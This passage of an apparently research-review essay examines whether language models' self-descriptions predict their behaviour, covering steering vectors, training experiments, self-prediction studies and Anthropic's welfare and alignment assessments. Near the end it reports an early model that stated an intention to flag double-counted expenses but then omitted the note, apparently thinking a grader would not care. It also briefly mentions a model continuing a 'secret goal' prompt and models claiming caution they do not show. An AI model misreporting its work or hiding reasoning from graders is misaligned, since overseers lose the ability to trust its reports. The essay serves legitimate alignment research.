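Self-assessments therefore moved in the same direction as conduct when the models became worse and when they improved. This fits an account with one broad persona better than one with separate personas for surveys and conversation. Across the fifteen model versions, self-assessed and judged harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. But the versions come from only three models, so much of the correlation reflects the large difference between released and harmful versions.

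After corrective training on trivia, the models described themselves as far less harmful than before, but their replies had improved much less. Part of this gap could come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so one bad reply in ten was enough for a high score. The replies of the smallest model trained on code also departed from the general pattern, becoming slightly more harmful after the correction (.23 against .21).

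Narrower training can have the opposite effect on self-reports. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter, when suggesting recipes. One version learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced the ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. On 100 new dishes, the share of answers with none of the five rose from 4 per cent to about 90 per cent in both versions. But when Agarwal asked the model to list ingredients that it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, the average number of banned ingredients it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16 in one version and 0.07 in the other.

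This looks like a simulated respondent who knows nothing about the model's habits, but another result suggests a simpler cause. When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes, compared with 36 and 14 per cent for the trained versions. Training had made the models less likely to use these words, whoever the question was about, and a model that avoids the word "garlic" cannot easily report that it avoids garlic. Adding twenty examples of correct self-description to the training recipes did not help.

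Agarwal also reports that the model's account of which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because the same analysis records garlic as avoided in only 19 per cent of cases, which cannot be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients nine times in ten.

### Persona vectors

Steering changes a model while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy, maliciousness and a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to invent facts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect activations from the model with the trait and without it, and subtract one average from the other:

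v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

They can then add the vector to the activations at a chosen strength α:

h_new = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait without changing the activations, by measuring how far they lie along v.

Steering is useful for comparing methods because a researcher can apply exactly the same change during a questionnaire and during a task, in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built steering vectors in nine ways. Five used personality descriptions, and one of these followed Chen's recipe with the description "risk-seeking and bold". Two used the model's own choices in a task, and two used instructions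 to take or avoid risk in that task.

The behavioural measures were the card game from the researchers' earlier study and a balloon task, in which each pump adds to the reward but may burst the balloon. The self-report measures were a Big Five questionnaire, scored for the profile typical of risk-takers, and a questionnaire about specific risky activities. Each combination of vector, model and measure was one test. The researchers counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

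| Source of the vector | Behaviour changed | Self-report changed |
|---|---|---|
| Personality descriptions | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | weak and inconsistent effects |
| Instructions about the task | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The instructions seem to be the exception, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as telling the model to turn over as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed these and other surface features from the vectors, 32 per cent of the effect remained.

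A description of a bold risk-taker therefore changed how the models answered questions about themselves but not how they played, as the simulated-respondent reading predicts. This result is hard to explain under the persona reading, because the tasks were fairly similar to a questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues measured both from the probabilities of a few possible answers to a single prompt. Still, a proponent of the persona reading could argue that a game and a survey are different settings.

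The results for the vectors from the models' own choices are more compatible with the instrument reading than the table suggests. Only 7 per cent of the vectors' effect carried over from one task to the other. They seem to have changed how a model played one game rather than its general attitude to risk, so an accurate questionnaire about risk in general would probably not detect the change.

The researchers also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report. When both vectors pointed towards risk or both towards caution, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91 per cent of cases. When the researchers reversed one vector, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. So an experimenter can produce agreement by changing two unrelated things at once. Agreement after an intervention is therefore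 good evidence of a shared trait only if a single change caused both effects.

Other steering studies have had more success with behaviour. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), strengthening internal features related to agreeableness improved a model's scores for prosocial behaviour and handling conflict in written social scenarios. The choice of task may explain the difference, as it may with the earlier persona prompts. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study with a third pattern, in which Big Five directions were good at detecting a trait but weaker at changing it.

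### Why success in a trained model may not carry over

A model that correctly reports a newly trained habit may still be wrong about the habits it had at release. The experiments usually train in one simple and extreme tendency, such as always preferring the gamble. Differences between released models are smaller and depend more on the situation. The experiments also train the habit last, whereas a developer's further training might leave a model with a description that no longer matches its habit.

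*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models as released on nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. Some of the twelve entries were the same model with and without written reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would show the behaviour in different conditions, for instance on questions from different school subjects. These predictions correlated only .04 with what the model did. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave .28.

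The released models seem to have described a typical AI assistant. In the score formula, this assistant is a simulated respondent shared by nearly all models, which would leave little room for accurate differences between their self-reports. The .04 comes from comparing conditions within a model, so it is not another estimate of Contreras's .09.

Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training. The improvement did not carry over to other evaluations, and learning to predict behaviour across whole conditions did not improve predictions about single questions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something it computes while reading one prompt, but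 that no single computation contains its rate of caving in over hundreds of conversations. If so, training can teach the model a fact about itself but not a general ability to observe its own habits.

Steering is also limited because a vector may push the activations into states that ordinary conversations rarely produce, where the link between words and conduct could be different.

### A study that combines the tests

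One feasible study would measure caution about ambiguous requests in four ways, independently varying whether the model describes itself or acts and whether the setting resembles a survey or a conversation. Most existing studies don't separate these two distinctions.

| | Survey-like setting | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | A balanced questionnaire with numbered answers | A user asks in ordinary chat how the assistant handles such requests |
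| Conduct | Risk ratings that the model enters in a form, with half the scales reversed | Replies to ambiguous requests, which people rate for caution |

Every measure would have two halves with different items or messages, so that researchers could check its reliability, and each would take place in a fresh conversation. The readings then predict different patterns of agreement:

| Pair of measures | Simulated respondent | Instruments at fault, now repaired | Method-specific personas |
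|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and self-description in chat | High, if the same character answers both | High | Low |
| Questionnaire and risk ratings in the form | Low | High | High |
| Questionnaire and replies in chat | Low | High | Low |
| Risk ratings in the form and replies in chat | High if models have the trait, low if not | High | Low |

Researchers can test whether balancing helped by scoring the forward-keyed statements alone, then the full balanced set, and comparing both scores with the human ratings. If the instrument reading is right, the balanced score should show clearly better agreement with those ratings.

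The study would need about 50 released models from as many developers as possible. Contreras gives that figure for confirming a single correlation of .40, but comparing two correlations takes more data. Fifty models would almost certainly be enough to distinguish a correlation of .75 from one of .15, but distinguishing .40 from zero would take about 90, if the two correlations are treated as independent. A study of 50 models could therefore detect strong personas but might miss weak ones. A sample of that size is realistic, since Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models.

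The training experiment could use ten of the open models, each from a different family. Researchers would make five new versions of each one:

- more cautious, trained on replies in conversation;
- less cautious, trained on replies in conversation;
- more cautious, trained on risk ratings in the form;
- less cautious, trained on risk ratings in the form;
- a control, trained on the same amount of neutral material.

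None of the training examples would mention the assistant's character. Around a thousand examples per version should be enough, judging by the 800 trivia questions and 900 recipes in the experiments above. With ten models, a comparison of the more and less cautious versions has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference as large as the standard deviation of that difference across models. Earlier training experiments produced very large changes, so ten models should be enough.

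After training, every version would be scored on all four measures. Suppose training on conversations makes the replies more cautious. If the form ratings and both self-descriptions also become more cautious, the versions differ in one general trait that self-report can measure. If the form ratings change but the self-descriptions do not, the self-descriptions describe a character other than the one producing the replies and ratings. If only the replies and the self-description in chat change, the training has altered a conversational persona. In that case, training on the form should change the form ratings and the questionnaire answers.

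Two controls would guard against known errors. First, each model would answer the self-description questions again, this time about AI assistants in general. If those answers change as much as the answers about itself, training has altered the model's use of certain words or its picture of assistants, as it apparently did with Agarwal's ingredients. Second, the 50 released models would answer the ambiguous requests again with their completed questionnaires still in the conversation. This would measure how much agreement comes from seeing the questionnaire.

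Human ratings would account for most of the cost. Contreras collected a median of 37 per model, which gave his caution scores a reliability of .62. About 90 per model would raise this to .80, by the standard formula for adding ratings. The 50 released models in two arrangements and the 50 trained versions would produce 150 sets of replies, which would need 13,500 ratings. At Contreras's rate of US$2.50 for a session of six ratings, paying the raters would cost about US$5,600 before fees.

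The researchers would have to fix the four measures, the two kinds of setting and the predicted patterns before collecting data. A mixed result is quite possible, with a modest general trait, some effect of setting and a questionnaire that captures neither very well. The researchers could still use this design to estimate the size of each part. If the two halves of every measure agree but no measure agrees with any other, the models have four separate habits and no general trait of caution for a self-report to describe.

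## When should a model's description of itself be believed?

A pharmacy that wants a cautious chat assistant for its website cannot wait for a study of fifty models. A candidate's description of itself as cautious is useful evidence only if cautious models describe themselves that way more often than careless ones do. If 95 per cent of both kinds do so, the description doesn't help the pharmacy choose. The three readings disagree about what, if anything, makes the two rates differ.

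### What "I am cautious" is evidence of

If a model's answers describe a simulated respondent, they are evidence of what texts of this kind usually contain. In an extreme example, Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI obsessed with paperclips is a common figure in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Similarly, the answer "I am cautious" could come from the many existing descriptions of responsible assistants. Researchers should therefore not use such answers to predict the model's conduct, but they can still use them to study how training shapes the way a model presents itself, as Contreras intends with his questionnaire.

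If the question is at fault, the model's statement may reflect a real tendency but record it badly. The pharmacy should then improve the question before using the answer. It could also add the opposite statement, that the assistant is careless, and disregard both answers if the model agrees with both. Even after these changes, a small difference between two models' scores means little.

On the persona reading, a model's description of itself describes how it behaves in settings like the one where it gave the description. An answer on a numbered form helps predict answers on other forms. To learn how the model behaves on its website, the pharmacy would have to ask it in the site's chat window, with the pharmacy's system prompt in place, and it shouldn't apply the answer to a different product.

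Under all three readings, anyone relying on a model's description of itself should compare it with a sample of what the model does in the setting where it will work, and trust the behaviour if the two disagree. Contreras likewise recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on rated samples of its behaviour. Neither a second questionnaire nor a model judge whose ratings nobody has compared with people's can replace this check. Kocielnik and colleagues add that researchers should validate the questions, the task and the conversational setting together, because a questionnaire that works in one combination may fail in another.

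This rule removes much of the appeal of self-report, which was that researchers didn't have to record how a model behaves. Self-report could still save work if someone has already shown that it predicts behavior for similar models in a similar setting.

### Choosing the more cautious of two models

A correlation doesn't tell the pharmacy how often it would choose correctly. To work this out, take two models at random. Let x be the difference between their self-reports and y the difference between their observed scores, each divided by its standard deviation. Choosing by self-report is correct when x and y have the same sign. If the scores are bivariate normal (roughly, two bell curves linked by a straight-line trend), then:

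y = r x + sqrt(1 − r²) e

Here r is the correlation between self-reported and observed scores, and e is a normally distributed remainder unrelated to x. On a graph of x against e, the points scatter equally in all directions from the centre, so the chance of landing in any wedge is its share of the full circle. The wedge in which x and y are both positive has an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and so does the opposite wedge, in which both are negative. Dividing the two together by the full circle, 2π, gives:

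P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The chance improves when the two models describe themselves very differently. If their self-reports are d standard deviations apart, it is:

P(correct order) = Φ(r d / sqrt(2(1 − r²)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The table shows the results of both formulas for Contreras's correlations. An order counts as correct when it matches the human ratings.

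| Basis for the choice | r | Any two models | Two models 2 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, average of five scales | .09 | 53% | 55% |
| Self-report, Verbosity | .40 | 63% | 73% |
| Self-report, Guardedness | −.14 | 46% | 42% |
| LLM judges, average of five scales | .51 | 67% | 80% |
| LLM judges, Guardedness | .63 | 72% | 87% |

Choosing between two models by coin toss would be right half the time, and using an average self-report instead adds about three correct choices in every hundred. At r = .09, the model with the higher self-report would average only .05 standard deviations higher on the trait than a model picked at random, compared with .56 if the choice were always right.

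The pharmacy cares most about guardedness, and on that scale self-report does slightly worse than a coin toss. Picking the model that claims *less* caution isn't justified either, because the confidence interval for this correlation corresponds to anything from 34 to 55 per cent, which includes 50. It would be better to send both models some typical customer questions and have an LLM judge rate the replies for caution. The 72 per cent figure may be a little optimistic for a new setting, since the judges and the people in Contreras's study rated replies to the same messages.

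These percentages measure agreement with noisy human ratings. Against noise-free ratings, the average self-report would be right about 55 per cent of the time, and the self-report of Verbosity about 75 per cent. The percentages also assume that scores follow a bell curve, and 25 models are too few to check this closely.

### Habits, virtues, intentions and inner states

Some self-descriptions deserve more trust than others. Self-reports seemed to follow human ratings on only one scale, verbosity, which covers countable habits such as ending replies with an offer of further help. But these habits are also the easiest to check. A short program can count closing offers in a few hundred replies, so the self-report is seldom needed.

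A model's description of itself is harder to trust for evaluative traits such as caution, kindness and honesty, because post-training can teach the model to claim them whether or not it acts accordingly. An unflattering answer isn't necessarily more credible, since Claude Opus 4.6's low self-reported score for Guardedness did not match what human raters saw.

A model's stated intention to do something specific is more useful, mainly within the same conversation, but even there the model may not follow through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an early version of the model that was checking expenses and found a receipt that broke several overlapping rules. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. A stated intention is therefore worth checking against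 the result.

Reports of inner states, such as "I feel uneasy about refusing", have no agreed outside criterion, so there is no second score to correlate with the self-report and the ranking formula doesn't apply. A model may give the same report every time, but that only establishes reliability. Contreras warns against treating his questionnaire scores as evidence of inner states.

Researchers can measure some internal quantities, though, including the probabilities a model assigns to words. They have used these, along with the model's future replies, to test whether its descriptions of itself contain information that an outsider could not work out.

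### Can a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the same facts about the first. They asked, for example, what the second character of the first model's reply to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the prompt separately to see what it did.

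Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time on new kinds of task, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 to 36.6 per cent, so the results can't be explained simply by one model being the better predictor.

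Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model internally computes the reply it would give and then works out the requested property from that reply.

This would also explain the models' failures. They could not beat the simple guess when predicting the length of their replies, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, all of which depend on long texts. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when challenged with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

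Later studies questioned whether the original advantage came from self-knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers could match its own behaviour best even without self-knowledge. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, with only one sentence in each pair grammatical. For each pair, they calculated which sentence a model assigned the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English.

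Song, Mahowald and Hu correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with every other model's. More similar models agreed more closely, but after controlling for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. When two versions of a model differed only in their random starting values, each one's answers matched the other's probabilities about as well as its own. Unlike Binder's team, the researchers did not train the models to predict themselves, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

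*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an interpretation that fits both. It concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this does not require awareness of their own processing.

Other tests have also given mixed results:

- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge whether they had written a sentence at a high or low sampling temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), other models could infer this from the same prompt and sentence, and self-reflection gave no advantage in accuracy.
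- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning first.
- *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found no relationship between scores on a self-knowledge task and a model's general ability or release date, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge of itself.

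*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which models' advantage in predicting their own behavior was often limited to simple settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, still describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

### Predicting refusals is not the same as reporting caution

Of these tests, the one closest to the pharmacy's problem is about refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in several wordings, and then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. The requests ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous.

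| Model | Correct overall | Correct on requests it refused only some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 78–79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66–69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 56–67% |

The models were least accurate on the uncertain cases, where a prediction would be most useful. Gondil did not ask one model to predict another's refusals, so the high overall figures may come from general knowledge of what assistants refuse. For some models, stated confidence helped identify which predictions were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85 per cent of its predictions, and 98.3 per cent of those were correct, but only 76.3 per cent of Llama's most confident predictions were correct.

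Asking a model about a particular request is clearly better than asking broadly about its caution. But even accurate predictions do not validate a trait questionnaire, because a trait score has to compare models and these predictions only compare requests within one model. Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 errors in 900 predictions, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal that did not happen. GPT-5.2 made 100 errors, predicting 45 refusals that did not happen and missing 55 that did. Counting predicted refusals would therefore overstate Claude Sonnet 4's caution relative to GPT-5.2's by about 7 percentage points. If their real refusal rates differed by less than that, the predictions could rank the two models in the wrong order, even though about 90% of them were right.

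Predicting the second character of a reply also avoids the difficulty that Blandfort and Pawar identified, because it depends on one prompt rather than a habit that shows over many conversations. Binder's models were trained on thousands of examples of their task, whereas questionnaire studies usually test models without such training. Self-prediction failed in the tests on long replies and on giving way to a user, which are closer to the behaviour that trait questionnaires cover.

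### How Anthropic uses Claude's descriptions of itself

Developers also collect self-descriptions to study a model's possible welfare. Anthropic included a welfare report in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and a longer one in the card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. For the later report, automated interviewers asked the model 41 questions about its circumstances, about 25 times each, varying their style and follow-up questions. On questions about potentially negative aspects of its situation, the model also rated its feelings from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive).

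The average rating was 4.66, slightly above neutral. When Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones, the ratings differed by only 0.58 points. An LLM judge scored the consistency of the model's positions at 7.56 out of 10. These are useful checks of reliability, but a model giving well-rehearsed answers would pass them too.

Of the model's responses, 96.9 per cent included a warning that its self-reports were unreliable because it could not introspect well, and 74.1 per cent included a suggestion that training might explain its positive answers. Anthropic considers the concern about training valid but does not treat its presence in the responses as evidence that training has distorted the reports, since the training data may just contain more discussion of the problem. This position is consistent because a disclaimer is also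 a self-description and needs the same kind of support as a claim to be content.

The model's estimate of how likely it was to be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right, changed considerably with the context. It averaged 41 per cent in automated interviews, but ranged from 15 to 35 per cent in three longer interviews with researchers, in which the model could read internal documents and a draft of the report. Anthropic suggests that the model may have anchored on the lower estimates of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, after reading about them in that model's system card.

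Anthropic nevertheless uses the model's choices between possible changes to its circumstances and improvements in helpfulness to help decide which changes to pursue. It also now interviews unfinished versions of the model at regular intervals during post-training. It cautions that broader training can shape self-reports even when nobody trains them directly. When Anthropic asked the model about its constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended values, it said it was measuring only stated endorsement.

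In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic may mistake the character that appears in an obvious welfare interview for the true one, a concern close to the persona reading. He had argued in the earlier *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 had "learned to give approved answers on self-reports", and in *Claude Opus 5* he maintains that his criticisms still apply to the newer assessment. Interviews in more varied settings would answer part of the objection but could not show which of the resulting descriptions, if any, was accurate.

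For claims about safety, Anthropic can compare what the model says with what it does. Its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 5 draws on simulated conversations, monitoring of the model's use inside the company and readings of its internal activations. Anthropic reads the activations partly because the model's written reasoning may leave something out. In the expense audit, they suggested the model was thinking that a grader "likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's visible text mentioned a grader.
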